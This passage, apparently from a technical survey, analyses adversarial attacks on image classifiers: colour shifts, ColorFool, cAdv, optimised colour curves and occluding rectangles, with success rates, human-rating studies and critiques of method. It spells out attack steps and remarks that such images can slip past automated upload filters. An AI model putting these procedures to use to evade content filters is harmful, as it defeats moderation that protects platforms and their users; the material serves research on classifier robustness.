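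A hue rotation or a saturation multiplier leaves near-grey pixels almost untouched, so the more of them an image has, the less of it these changes affect. Mixing or an additive saturation shift can still change those pixels. A photograph of a concrete wall under a white sky would therefore be safe from the first try in Hosseini and Poovendran's search, which changed only the hue, but not from the later ones.

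All of these statistics describe the change to the pixels, while the change in the margin also depends on the network's gradients. They are therefore more useful for putting an upper limit on the damage than for predicting it. If no pixel's channels differ by more than 10 levels, no hue rotation can move any value by more than that. Vivid colours allow a large change, but the network may not react to it.

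### Classes with a typical colour

A network can learn to associate a colour with a label if the training photographs of that class share it. Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019) illustrate this in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*. They used gradients to adjust a program that colours greyscale photographs until the classifier gave the result a chosen wrong label. When the chosen label for a picture of a pretzel was "golf-cart", the program tinted the whole picture green, and photographs of golf carts usually contain plenty of grass. When the chosen label for a picture of a car was "tench", a fish, the program coloured the grey road blue, which a hue rotation could not have done.

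Bhattad and colleagues hypothesise that the network labelled the image a tench because the blue resembled the sea, but this is doubtful because tench live in fresh water. The gradients may also have produced other patterns that affected the label more than the colour did. Random hue and saturation shifts that Bhattad and colleagues applied to ImageNet photographs produced a chosen wrong label only 1.2% of the time, so a typical colour spread over the whole picture is rarely enough by itself.

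Measurements by class give firmer evidence. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) describes a test of GoogLeNet, a 2014 network, on greyscale versions of the ImageNet validation photographs. The results for groups of related classes differed enormously:

| Group or class | Change in greyscale (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Dishes | −67 |
| Fruits | −60 |
| Vegetables | −43 |
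| Wheeled vehicles | −3 |
| Measuring instruments | −1 |
| Seats, electronic equipment | 0 |
| Lifeboats (single class) | −84 |
| Tennis balls (single class) | −58 |
| Jack-o'-lanterns (single class) | −48 |
| Lipsticks (single class) | −42 |

The paper calls the group measure precision in one place and accuracy in others, so its definition is uncertain, but the gap between 60 points and 3 is too large for that to matter much. Manufactured objects mostly kept their labels, except for the four single classes in the table. The training photographs in each of those classes had a particular colour, while those of seats or wheeled vehicles varied widely. The researchers checked the photographs only after seeing the results, so this explanation is plausible but was not predicted in advance.

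They also examined how units inside the network responded to strawberries. The unit most relevant to the class responded to red objects, the next two to dots and bumps, and the fourth to natural objects with a triangular outline. Neither greyscale nor unripe strawberries activated the first unit, and the network often mislabelled both. The error can therefore occur without an attacker, in an ordinary photograph of an object with an unusual colour.

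*Colorful Image Colorization* (2016) used an automatic program to add colour to greyscale photographs, then gave the results to a VGG network. Across 48,000 ImageNet validation images, the classes whose recognition improved most included green snake, orange and goldfinch. Some other classes were recognised less well with the added colours than in greyscale. One of the program's common mistakes in those classes was giving animals a believable but wrong colour.

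### Rotated hues, class by class

Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured how often a true colour-channel attack succeeds on each class. They took the ImageNet validation photographs that VGG16 classified correctly and moved each channel's values to another channel in two ways, equivalent to hue rotations of 120 and 240 degrees. Because every photograph started with the correct label, the share that lost it is the attack success rate of a fixed change, with each rotation tried once per photograph. Averaged over the two rotations, this rate was 91.7% for the 42 school buses and 16.7% for the 21 minivans. It was at least 75% in 80 of the 1,000 classes.

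The 19 most affected classes are ten dog breeds, seven foods, the goldfinch and rapeseed, a crop with bright yellow flowers. Redbones (red-coated hounds), Rhodesian ridgebacks, potpies and French loaves lost every label under both rotations. Goldfinches lost 96.9% of their labels and oranges 98.6%. This agrees with the recolouring results from 2016, but the two experiments are not fully independent, because both used VGG networks and ImageNet validation photographs. Zebras and electric fans kept every label. Of the 19 least affected classes, 13 are manufactured objects and one is websites.

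The dog breeds are useful to compare because they share many rival classes. All ten of the badly affected breeds have red or tan in their coats. The two breeds among the least affected classes are the silver-grey Weimaraner, which kept 96.6% of its labels, and the white Sealyham terrier, which kept 98.7%. This fits the arithmetic, since a hue rotation barely changes grey or white. But it also barely changes black, and Rottweilers, which are mostly black, lost 98.8% of their labels. Their tan markings cover little of the dog, so the average colour change across the coat would have been a poor guide. The network may rely on the markings to tell Rottweilers from other dark breeds, or the recoloured background may have contributed.

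Wagner and colleagues also searched for the smallest set of pixel values that would keep VGG16's label unchanged. This left mostly yellow for school buses and mostly edges for minivans, often without the car's original colour, which supports the idea that VGG16 relies on colour for one class and shape for the other. The difference in success rates is weaker support than it looks, because many minivans are silver, white or grey and would hardly change under a hue rotation. Tractors, streetcars and buckets are better evidence because they are often brightly painted but come in many colours. All three classes kept about 96% or more of their labels.

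Comparing rotations of 120 and 240 degrees avoids several of these difficulties. For any pixel, the two rotations change the three channels by the same set of amounts, assigned to different channels, so the L2 and L∞ distances are identical. The photographs, their classes and their original margins are also the same. Yet 15 of 21 minivans kept their labels under one rotation and 20 under the other. With so few photographs, the gap could be due to chance, but if it is real, it must come from the direction in which the colours moved. Most of the other listed classes are so close to 0% or 100% that the two rotations could not differ by much.

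### Broad and narrow lists of classes

Colour matters less when the labels are broad. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* reports that three networks tested in 2017, sorting images into 16 categories, lost 4.81% accuracy on average in greyscale, while human observers lost 1.88%. On a subset of ImageNet, which has much finer categories, *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) reports that the network VGG-M had an error rate of 27.5% in colour and 51.1% in greyscale. The comparison is rough because the networks and photographs differ, but it makes sense that colour should matter more for telling a goldfinch from another small bird than for telling a bird from a car.

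Colour also helps people recognise fruit and other natural objects but makes little difference for objects such as aeroplanes, according to psychological experiments cited by Singh, Bay and Mirabile (2020) in *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition*. Psychologists call this property of a class its colour diagnosticity. Singh and colleagues used the same design to test networks on photographs in their original colours, in greyscale and with the channels switched, which is the same as rotating the hue by 240 degrees.

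### Whether colour statistics predict success

Singh and colleagues also used the Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure how much the switch altered each channel's histogram, which counts how many pixels have each value. The divergence is 0 for identical histograms and grows as they become more different. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch on six collections.

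| Collection (number of classes) | Histogram change after switch | Original | Greyscale | Switched | Relative drop after switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-IIIT Pets (37) | 0.07 | 68.6 | 47.8 | 31.8 | 54% |
| STL-10 (10) | 0.10 | 70.3 | 64.1 | 52.5 | 25% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200) | 0.10 | 40.9 | 19.4 | 15.5 | 62% |
| CIFAR-100 (100) | 0.12 | 59.1 | 29.9 | 22.9 | 61% |
| Oxford-Flowers (102) | 0.13 | 92.0 | 16.9 | 9.7 | 89% |
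| CUB-200 birds (200) | 0.15 | 61.4 | 12.4 | 6.0 | 90% |

(The paper's table labels the Tiny ImageNet row "STL-10" as well, apparently by mistake.)

Wrong colours did more harm than missing ones in every collection. The difference reached 16 points for pets, compared with roughly 2 points between hue rotation and greyscale in the ImageNet tests by Kihara and colleagues. However, their average included small rotations of 36 degrees, while a 240-degree rotation is large.

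The collections whose histograms changed most also tended to lose the most accuracy. The rank correlation between the histogram change and the relative drop in accuracy is 0.81, where 1 would mean that both rank the collections in the same order. With only six collections, a correlation this strong, positive or negative, would occur by chance a little more than one time in 20. STL-10 and Tiny ImageNet have the same histogram change, but their relative drops are 25% and 62%. STL-10 has 10 classes and Tiny ImageNet has 200, and Singh and colleagues suggest the number of classes as a possible cause.

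Histograms are also an imperfect measure of the change. In a picture that is pure red on the left half and pure green on the right, swapping the red and green channels turns each half into the other colour. Both channels' histograms stay the same, because half of the values in each channel are still 0 and half are still 255.

The same paper provides a stronger objection to relying on image statistics. When the channels were switched, the accuracy of the network trained from scratch on Oxford-Flowers fell from 92.0% to 9.7%. Accuracy fell from 97.4% to 56.3% for a network that started from ImageNet weights, and only from 97.2% to 96.2% for one that had seen randomly switched channels at an earlier stage of training. The test photographs and the switch were the same for all three networks, so no statistic of the photographs could explain these differences.

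Kantipudi and colleagues plotted the channel histograms of six sample photographs before and after mixing. Mixing visibly rearranged the colours, while a one-pixel attack and a gradient-based attack changed the histograms little. Such attacks can also fool a network, so a wrong label doesn't require a large change in colour. The plots don't compare photographs that fooled the network with photographs that didn't, but the buckets and tractors suggest that a large change isn't sufficient either. The zebras aren't evidence either way, because a rotation hardly changes their coats.

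### What a test on single images must hold fixed

Results by class can't show whether colour statistics predict which images within a class will be misclassified after a colour change. Suppose a test set contains equally vivid photographs of oranges and tractors, as well as photographs of black-and-white zebras. If the classifier then mislabels nearly all the oranges but very few of the tractors or zebras, saturation will be correlated with misclassification over the whole set, even if it makes no difference within any of the three classes.

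A direct test could apply the same 100 hue angles to every correctly classified image and record p, the share of angles that fool the network. The result of a search over 1,000 tries would be less useful, because such a search can fool the network on nearly every image, which leaves little variation to explain. A logistic regression could then relate p to the image:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a_class + b₁ × margin + b₂ × size of change + b₃ × colour statistic.

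The constant a_class has a separate value for each class, so that images are compared only with others of the same class. The formula includes the original margin because pale or hazy photographs may have small margins even before the colour change.

Saturation probably acts mostly by making the change larger, so b₃ should shrink when the formula includes the size of the change. It could be near zero even if saturation matters. Fitting the formula without the size term would test whether saturation has any effect, and fitting it with the term would test whether saturation has an effect beyond making the change larger. The experimenter could also choose a different angle for each image so that every image changes by the same amount, such as a root-mean-square distance of 30 levels. A photograph whose channels nowhere differ by more than 30 levels may not reach that distance at any angle, so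 this test would apply only to fairly colourful images.

Such a test needs many classes. ImageNet has 50 validation photographs per class, and VGG16 classified between 15 and 48 of them correctly in the classes that Wagner and colleagues list. Classes in which every photograph fails at every angle, or no photograph fails at any angle, add nothing to a comparison within classes. The fitted formula should also predict failures on photographs that were not used to fit it.

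The most useful statistic to test may be one that uses the network's training data as well as the image. It would measure how far the altered colours lie from those of training photographs of the same class, compared with how far they lie from those of the nearest rival class. The result would be small for a bucket of almost any colour and large for a purple school bus.

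## Colour changes fitted to the image, and whether people notice them

Rotating every hue in a holiday photograph by 120 degrees turns the faces green, so anyone can tell that someone has altered it. From 2019, several attacks therefore chose the colour change to suit the picture. Some draw random colours but limit them to what looks natural in each part of the scene. Others use gradients to search among thousands of plausible recolourings. In direct comparisons, these attacks usually fool the network they target more often than the plain hue and saturation shift does, but their images don't reliably look more natural. In the largest test with human raters, images from the two fitted colour attacks looked more altered than those from the plain shift.

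### Random colours, region by region

ColorFool, which Shamsabadi published in 2020, needs only the photograph, the classifier's predicted label and a second network that divides photographs into regions. It works in Lab, a colour space with one number for lightness, L, and two for colour. The a channel runs from green (−128) to red (+127), and the b channel from blue (−128) to yellow (+127). The attack has four steps:

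1. The second network assigns the pixels to regions of 150 types.
2. ColorFool marks people, vegetation, sky and water as sensitive, because viewers know what colours to expect there.
3. It adds random shifts to a and b and leaves L alone. People keep their original colours, the other sensitive regions get limited shifts, and everything else can shift across the whole scale.
4. It converts the picture back to red, green and blue and runs the classifier. If the label hasn't changed, it draws new shifts.

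On try n of N, the program multiplies the shifts by n/N, so the first tries hardly change the picture.

The limits keep vegetation on the green and yellow side of the scale, and sky and water on the green and blue side. For a lawn whose a values run from −30 to −10 and whose b values run from 10 to 40, the limits allow a shift of −98 to +10 in a and −10 to +87 in b, so no pixel of the lawn becomes reddish or bluish.

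Holding L fixed avoids a weakness of the hue rotation, which can reverse the light and dark sides of an edge. But the program can't always keep the lightness the same. For example, no screen colour is both deep blue and as light as a nearly white wall, so turning the wall deep blue means forcing the values back into the valid range, which changes the lightness.

The list of sensitive regions also leaves out animals and food, so ColorFool may turn a fox purple or an orange blue. Many ImageNet classes are animals or foods, and VGG16's labels for dog breeds and fruit were among the most dependent on colour.

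Shamsabadi tested the attack on 3,000 ImageNet photographs, three from each class, alongside the plain hue and saturation shift, which was allowed up to 1,000 tries. A third attack, ColorFool-r, allows any colour in any region. The table shows the percentage of images made to fool ResNet-50 that changed the label given by ResNet-50 itself and by each of two networks the attacks never queried.

| Attack on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 | AlexNet |
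|---|---|---|---|
| Hue and saturation shift | 88.9 | 54.0 | 76.9 |
| ColorFool-r | 94.8 | 36.2 | 60.8 |
| ColorFool | 91.7 | 34.8 | 59.2 |

These rates count label changes among all the photographs, including those the network already mislabelled. AlexNet labelled only 51.7% correctly before any attack. When a label is wrong, another label often scores almost as high, so the attack success rate, which counts only photographs labelled correctly before the attack, would probably be somewhat lower.

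ColorFool's success rate was about 3 points higher than the plain shift's for ResNet-50 on ImageNet and 11 points higher on CIFAR-10, where it changed the classifier's label for 97.5% of images. Both attacks were allowed many tries. A single random hue rotation fooled VGG16 on a little over 14% of CIFAR-10 images, so most of the gap between one random shift and ColorFool probably comes from the repeated tries.

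Even a colour that isn't fitted to the image can greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy. *Adversarial Color Film* (2022) tested 27 uniform colour films, one at a time, on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Magenta lowered ResNet-50's accuracy the most, by 36.56 percentage points to 49.27%.

### Why the plain shift transferred better

An image transfers if it also fools a network that the attacker didn't use to make it. Shamsabadi tested 18 transfers across three image collections and three networks, and ColorFool did worse than the plain shift in 17 of them. He attributes this to the plain shift making large changes everywhere, including in regions that matter to the classifier. ColorFool-r counts against this explanation, because it can also recolour every region but transferred hardly better than ColorFool.

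A likelier cause is the factor n/N, which makes ColorFool start with tiny changes. ColorFool stops at the first change that works, so its images tend to have only just crossed into a wrong class on the attacked network. A small difference in another network's scores is enough to restore the correct label. The plain shift draws its hue from the whole colour wheel on the first try and often goes further than it needs to. The images made for AlexNet, the weakest of the three networks, fit this explanation. ColorFool could presumably stop early on most of them, and only 11.4% of them fooled ResNet-50, compared with 35.9% for the plain shift. A direct test would apply both attacks at the same strength.

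In 500 runs on each of 13 ImageNet photographs, most runs on a given photograph ended with the same wrong label despite different random draws. Many different recolourings seem to push the image towards a wrong class that it was already close to.

### Steering a colourisation network

The cAdv attack of Bhattad and colleagues uses a network that colours greyscale photographs. Users can guide this network with hints, which are small patches of colour at chosen points. The green pretzel and the blue road came from a version that altered the network's weights. The main version leaves the weights alone and adjusts the hints, and it works as follows:

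1. It keeps the L channel of the photograph, blurs the a and b channels slightly and groups the pixels into eight clusters by colour.
2. The colourisation network gives each pixel a probability for every possible colour. The entropy of these probabilities measures how uncertain the colour is. It is low for a road, which is nearly always grey, and high for an umbrella.
3. The attack copies 50 hints from the original photograph, all from the clusters with the lowest average entropy. A mask records where they are.
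4. The network colours the picture from the L channel, the hints and the mask. The classifier labels the result, and the attack computes the loss for the wrong label that it wants.
5. The gradient of this loss passes back through the classifier and the colourisation network to the hints and the mask, which the attack adjusts. It repeats steps 4 and 5 until the classifier gives the desired label and its confidence has settled.

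The attack doesn't change the weights of either network, though the attacker needs access to them to compute the gradient. The original hints make the network less likely to recolour the road, but the umbrella's colour can still change.

Bhattad and colleagues tested cAdv on correctly classified photographs from ten ImageNet classes. With hints from four clusters, the targeted version succeeded on 99.78% of images for ResNet-50, 99.83% for DenseNet-121 and 100% for VGG-19. The rate for random hue and saturation shifts was 1.2%, so fitting the colour changes to the image makes targeted attacks far more successful, probably because cAdv can place different colours in different parts of the picture.

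Transfer was more modest. Of the images made for ResNet-50, 28.6% also fooled DenseNet-121 and 31.0% fooled VGG-19.

Taking the 50 hints from more clusters makes the colours more faithful but the attack more fragile. After JPEG compression, which smooths away fine detail, 52.3% of the images made with hints from one cluster still fooled ResNet-50, compared with 38.2% of those made with hints from all eight. The share of human viewers who picked the altered image as the more realistic of a pair rose from 42.7% to 47.6%.

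A share of 50% would mean viewers were guessing, and Bhattad and colleagues conclude that people struggled to tell the images apart. The design makes this conclusion doubtful. Each trial showed an altered and an unaltered photograph for three seconds. Each attack had 200 altered images and their 200 originals but 600 different pairs, so at least 400 pairs must have shown two different photographs. Viewers' choices therefore depended partly on what the photographs showed. They picked altered images from the merganser class (a kind of duck) 65% of the time and from the photocopier class 30% of the time, and the pattern was much the same for a faint gradient-based attack. Such preferences pull the overall result towards 50% even if the colours look wrong.

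The same test gives better evidence for a narrower claim, that large changes disturb viewers less when they are smooth and follow the outlines of objects than when they look like noise. When a gradient-based attack changed single pixel values by up to 0.35 on average, viewers preferred its images only 33.2% of the time. The four-cluster version of cAdv changed some values by more, about 0.45, yet viewers preferred its images 47.3% of the time. However, the gradient-based attack's noise was larger in Euclidean length.

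### Optimised colour curves

Photo-editing software often has a curves tool, which maps each old brightness level of a channel to a new one. In *Adversarial Color Enhancement*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) used gradient descent to adjust the shape of such curves so that a classifier with known weights would mislabel a given photograph.

Each curve consists of K straight pieces of equal width, and each piece has one parameter, θ, equal to how far the curve rises over that piece. If every θ is 1/K, the curve is a straight diagonal and the image stays the same. For an old value x in piece k, the new value is

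θ₁ + … + θ_(k−1) + (Kx − k + 1) × θ_k.

With K = 4 pieces and rises of 0.35, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.20, a value of 0.4 lies in the second piece and becomes 0.35 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.50. Three such curves, one per colour channel, have only 12 parameters.

The attack in *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (2020) minimises the sum of two terms. The first is an attack loss from Carlini and Wagner, which falls as a wrong class's score rises relative to the correct class's. The second is a penalty that grows as the parameters move away from 1/K, which keeps the curves' output close to the original colours. Each step computes the gradient of the sum with respect to the parameters and adjusts all of them at once.

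When a uniform shift fails because positive and negative gradients cancel, a curve can still succeed. Suppose the red channel's gradients sum to +12 over the darker red values and −12 over the brighter ones. Adding the same amount of red everywhere then has no effect on the margin. A curve that lowers the darker reds by about 0.1 and raises the brighter ones by about 0.1 changes the margin by about −1.2 − 1.2 = −2.4. This would be enough to mislabel the fox, whose margin is 1.7, and would look to a viewer like a slight increase in the red channel's contrast.

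Curves adapt to the colour values in an image but not to its regions, so two pixels with the same red value get the same new red value, even if one is on a face and the other on a wall. *Adversarial Robustness Against Image Color Transformation within Parametric Filter Space* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) presents this as an advantage, because one continuous function controls the whole change and its parameters set clear limits on it. Such a function can't produce the isolated blotches that a region-by-region method can, but it also can't leave skin unchanged while recolouring a wall of a similar shade.

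*ALA* (2022) applies the same idea to lightness, which ColorFool deliberately does not change. The paper claims that its gradient-based search is more efficient than random search such as ColorFool's. This is plausible, since one gradient shows how to adjust every parameter, while a failed random draw gives little information about what to try next. But ColorFool works even when the attacker can see only the classifier's predicted label.

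### What people noticed

Shamsabadi's main evidence that ColorFool's images look natural was quality scores from a network that predicts how much people will like a picture. For the attacks on ResNet-50, ColorFool's ImageNet images scored 5.24, the unaltered photographs 5.23 and the plain shift 4.80. But ColorFool-r, whose colours Shamsabadi calls unrealistic, also scored 5.24.

In the SCOOTER study, published in 2025 and revised in 2026, Fazlija and colleagues tested six attacks with human participants. Three change colours: the plain hue and saturation shift, cAdv, and the method from *Natural Color Fool* (2022), which gives each region colours drawn from real photographs and then refines them. The other three, DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA, use diffusion models, the kind of network behind many image generators. They did not test ColorFool or the colour curves.

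All six attacks targeted a ResNet-50 with adversarial training, using 2,966 ImageNet photographs. The researchers chose photographs that the network classified correctly with high confidence and removed any that already looked edited. The 346 participants had passed tests of colour vision, comprehension and attention. Each rated 50 real and 50 altered photographs, one at a time, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real").

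| Attack | Success rate | Altered images | Real images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue and saturation shift | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

Fazlija and colleagues set the tolerance for the gap at 0.2 points because average ratings for real photographs varied by roughly that much between random groups of 50 participants. They then ran an equivalence test, which assumes the gap is larger than the tolerance and rejects that assumption only if the ratings are close enough. None of the six attacks passed, and the smallest gap was more than five times the tolerance.

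Failing an equivalence test doesn't alone prove that two things differ, since a small or noisy study can also fail it. But here the p-value for the assumption that real images rate more than 0.2 higher was 1.000 for every attack, so a test in the opposite direction would have found very strong evidence of a noticeable difference.

The plain shift scored better than both fitted colour attacks, but the attacks were not rated on the same photographs. Participants saw only images that had fooled the network, which were about 420 photographs for the plain shift and about 2,700 for Natural Color Fool. The larger set included many photographs on which the plain shift had failed after 1,000 tries, and these may have needed stronger changes. Fazlija and colleagues also observe that the plain shift tended to produce subtle greyish colours, while cAdv added distinct patches and Natural Color Fool often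 coloured the whole picture strongly. Rating only the photographs on which all three attacks succeeded would show how much of the difference comes from the method.

The choice of photographs also helps to explain the low success rates. The plain shift had changed 88.9% of ResNet-50's labels in the ColorFool tests, which used randomly chosen photographs and an ordinary network. In the SCOOTER study it had to overcome both adversarial training and high initial confidence. It also transferred poorly there. An ordinary ResNet-50 still classified 95.3% of the successful hue-shifted images correctly, compared with 74.5% for cAdv and 65.6% for Natural Color Fool. In the ColorFool tests, the plain shift had transferred better than the fitted attack. Which kind of attack transfers better evidently depends on the photographs, the networks and the particular method, so neither result supports a general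 rule.

Most of the automatic scores matched the raters' judgments poorly. Natural Color Fool ranked first of the six on eight such scores combined, although people rated its images lowest. ColorFool's high score is therefore weak evidence that people would accept its images.

### Visible changes that still work

The participants knew that some photographs were altered, and their instructions described unnatural colours and photo filters as signs of modification. They spent about six seconds on each image in the colour experiments. Someone scrolling through a website would look less carefully. Even a viewer who notices odd colours may blame a filter or a bad camera, because plenty of ordinary photographs have been edited with an app.

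A program that sorts uploads or blocks banned pictures acts on the label, and often no person looks at the picture. An obvious change then does the attacker no harm as long as the content stays recognisable, as with the pirated boxing match. The SCOOTER participants weren't asked to name the objects, so their ratings don't show that the content stayed recognisable. Colour changes that keep the shapes usually leave it recognisable, except where colour distinguishes one class from another, as with lemons and limes.

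A defender could also automate the check. Fazlija and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that handles images and text, much the same instructions as the participants. It gave negative ratings to 89.1% of the hue-shifted images, 90.2% of those from cAdv and 94.7% of those from Natural Color Fool. Each image cost less than a fifth of a cent to check. The model gave positive ratings to 95.8% of the real photographs, but the researchers had already removed any with filters or watermarks. Among ordinary uploads, many images with harmless edits would probably get negative ratings too.

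An attacker who expects nobody to inspect the picture has little reason to keep its colours natural and can use whichever method fools the network most often. If someone might inspect it, the attacker's options are much less effective. AdvPP's pictures came closest to passing as real, but the method fooled the network on only 8.1% of the photographs.

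## Covering part of the image with a plain square

An attacker can also paint one black square over the middle of a photograph, leaving the colours elsewhere unchanged. If the square's position, size and colour are the same for every image, the attack needs no search. The network's label may change because the square hides something the network relied on, or because the network responds to the square itself.

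### What a square removes and what it adds

A square with sides of s pixels covers a fraction (s / 224)² of a 224 by 224 pixel image. With sides of 50 pixels, it covers 2,500 of the 50,176 pixels, or 4.98%. Doubling the side quadruples the area but only doubles the border.

| Side (pixels) | Area covered | Border (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.5% | 64 |
| 50 | 5.0% | 200 |
| 71 | 10.0% | 284 |
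| 100 | 19.9% | 400 |
| 123 | 30.2% | 492 |
| 158 | 49.8% | 632 |

The border matters because the square adds four straight edges and a flat region of colour as well as hiding part of the photograph. *OASIC* (Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt, 2025) likewise describes how an object that blocks the view removes visible information and adds a pattern that can mislead the classifier. The first-order formula combines these two effects, because each covered pixel contributes its gradient times the difference between the fill and the old colour. Separating them would require an image in which the covered region is missing, with nothing in its place.

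A convolutional network, such as VGG16 or ResNet-50, slides small filters over a complete grid of pixels, so it can't process an image with a hole in it. A vision transformer cuts the image into tiles, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each tile into a list of numbers called a token. Its later layers work on the set of tokens, so a researcher can remove part of the image by leaving some tokens out.

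Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, used this property on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They blacked out more and more tiles for a ResNet-50 and dropped the same tiles for ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. ResNet-50's labels changed quickly, even when they blacked out the least important tiles first, and shifted towards "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". By the time the black tiles covered a quarter of the image, most of its new labels had little to do with the original ones. ViT-S kept more of its labels and made more sensible errors, such as relabelling a flatworm as a sea slug.

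Jain and colleagues also tested ViT-S with the tiles blacked out instead of removed. The model still did much better than ResNet-50, but worse than it did with the tiles removed. Both versions hide the same part of the photograph, so the difference between the two ViT-S results measures the effect of the black tiles themselves.

These results probably overstate what a single square adds. Some of the example pictures have 75 black tiles, which cover 38% of the image and have up to 4,800 pixels of border. One square of the same area has a border of about 550 pixels. Scattered black tiles also look rather like a crossword. When Jain and colleagues used much larger tiles, the drift towards unrelated classes weakened, as expected if the borders are part of the cause.

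A single rectangle can push a network towards a particular class. In *On Pitfalls of Measuring Occlusion Robustness through Data Distortion*, Marcu (2022) covered part of each CIFAR-10 test image and counted how many extra wrong labels went to each class. An ordinary ResNet-18 tended to choose "truck", which Marcu attributes to the rectangle's strong horizontal and vertical edges. Marcu doesn't present the experiment as a rigorous measurement. "Truck" may instead be the network's default when the evidence for the correct class is gone, since it has to give some label. Covering the same area with irregular blobs would help to distinguish between these explanations.

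### Black, white, grey and mean fills

The fill colour determines how far the covered pixels move. If the old values in one channel have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the fill has the value f, the root-mean-square change is

√(σ² + (μ − f)²).

Suppose the covered region has a mean of 140 and a standard deviation of 50 in every channel, and the whole image has a mean of 110.

| Fill | Value | Root-mean-square change |
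|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 149 |
| White | 255 | 125 |
| Mid-grey | 128 | 51 |
| Mean of the whole image | 110 | 58 |

Filling the region with its own mean causes the smallest possible change, 50. Black would change a dark region less than white would, so neither is always the stronger fill.

A mean-coloured square can do harm even when it changes pixel values only slightly, because it wipes out all the detail beneath it and usually leaves a visible outline. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns that replacing pixels with their mean, or any other fixed value, doesn't necessarily remove information. When Jain and colleagues filled the tiles with the average colour of the dataset, or with one random colour per image, ResNet-50 behaved much as it had with black tiles. Blurring the tiles did less harm, but a blurred tile still shows roughly what was there and has softer edges.

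Two fills can do similar harm on average even if they affect individual images differently. Jain and colleagues tested this indirectly with LIME, a method that covers random sets of regions and estimates how much each region contributes to a class's score. They ran it with eight fills: black, white and the six brightest pure colours. For ResNet-50, the regions that LIME ranked as most important with one fill overlapped with those from another fill barely more than random rankings would. An attacker who can try several colours on one image may therefore find that only some of them work. But LIME covers about half the regions at a time, so the colour may matter less for one central square.

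Some papers describe the square's colour only as "zero", which can mean two colours. Software often subtracts the dataset's average colour from an image before passing it to the network. A zero inserted before this step is black, while a zero inserted afterwards is the average colour, which is a brownish grey for ImageNet.

### One square in a fixed or random place

In one test, *CutMix* (2019) fills a square in the middle of each ImageNet validation photograph with zeros and varies its side from 0 to 224 pixels. The results appear as a graph, but the two endpoints for an ordinary ResNet-50 are easy to work out. Its accuracy is 76.3% with no square and 0.1% with a 224-pixel square, because every picture is then identical and gets the same label, which is correct for one class in 1,000. The paper reports significantly fewer errors for networks trained on pictures with missing squares or with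 rectangles pasted in from other photographs.

Marcu reports that an ordinary ResNet-18 had an accuracy of 40.6% on CIFAR-10 when a rectangle covered 30% of each image. A ResNet-18 trained with CutMix, which pastes rectangles into training images, reached 82.4%. A third network, trained on pairs of images mixed along irregular outlines, reached 82.7%, and its accuracy was still 63.6% when the covered area grew to half of each image.

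The visible 70% of each picture therefore held enough information to label at least 82% of the images correctly. Ordinary networks in the channel-mixing experiments scored 91% to 94% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. If this ResNet-18 was similar, its accuracy fell by roughly 50 percentage points, and lost information can explain only about 10 of them. The rest came from the network's failure to use what was still visible or from its response to the rectangle.

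Vision transformers seem to classify partly covered images more accurately than convolutional networks do. *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (2021) compared a large vision transformer with BiT, a large convolutional network, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Random squares hid 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of each picture, and the transformer was more accurate at every level. The paper credits attention, which lets a transformer combine information from distant tiles, but the evidence for this is weak because the two networks also differ in other ways. The comparison by Jain and colleagues also favours the transformer, and its models are more closely matched. Their ResNet-50 and ViT-S have 26 and 22 million parameters and trained on the same photographs with the same basic augmentations.

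### Searching for the most damaging rectangles

All these tests give the attacker one try per image. An attacker who can query the network may instead search for the position where a rectangle most disrupts classification. This search doesn't require knowing how the rectangle's position relative to the object affects the result.

Fawzi and Frossard (2016), in *Measuring the effect of nuisance variables on classifiers*, placed three rectangles on a photograph and set every covered pixel to zero. Two opposite corners define each rectangle, so the search has 12 coordinates to adjust. It uses Metropolis sampling, a random walk that favours damaging positions:

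1. Start with three random rectangles.
2. Shift the coordinates by small random amounts, with a standard deviation of 5.
3. Run the classifier. The score is the total probability of all the wrong labels, multiplied by a factor that falls as the rectangles cover more pixels.
4. If the new score is higher, keep the new rectangles. If it is lower, keep them with a probability equal to the new score divided by the old one.
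5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 1,000 iterations.

For example, if the current rectangle scores 0.30, the walk always moves to a proposed rectangle that scores 0.40, and moves to one that scores 0.15 half the time. Sometimes accepting a lower score lets it leave a position that no small shift would improve. The search needs the classifier's probabilities but not its gradients.

The factor in step 3 is exp(−O / σ²), where O is the number of covered pixels and σ is 2,000. As printed, this would lower the score by only about 1% even if the rectangle covered an entire 224 by 224 photograph, so either the formula contains an error or the penalty barely discouraged large rectangles.

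Fawzi and Frossard tried the search on VGG-Face, a network that recognises people. In one case, rectangles on a photograph of the actor Daniel Craig made the network identify him as the actress Anna Gunn. A fairly small rectangle over the nose was often enough to change the network's answer. They chose the examples they displayed from rectangles that had caused an error and gave no success rate, so the experiment shows that such rectangles exist but not how common they are.

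Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020), in *PatchAttack*, measured success rates on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They ran the random walk with grey rectangles and compared it with a search based on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn a high reward. For each photograph, a small network called an agent chooses the coordinates of three rectangles, one number at a time. The reward for an untargeted attack is

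ln(1 − p) − A / σ²,

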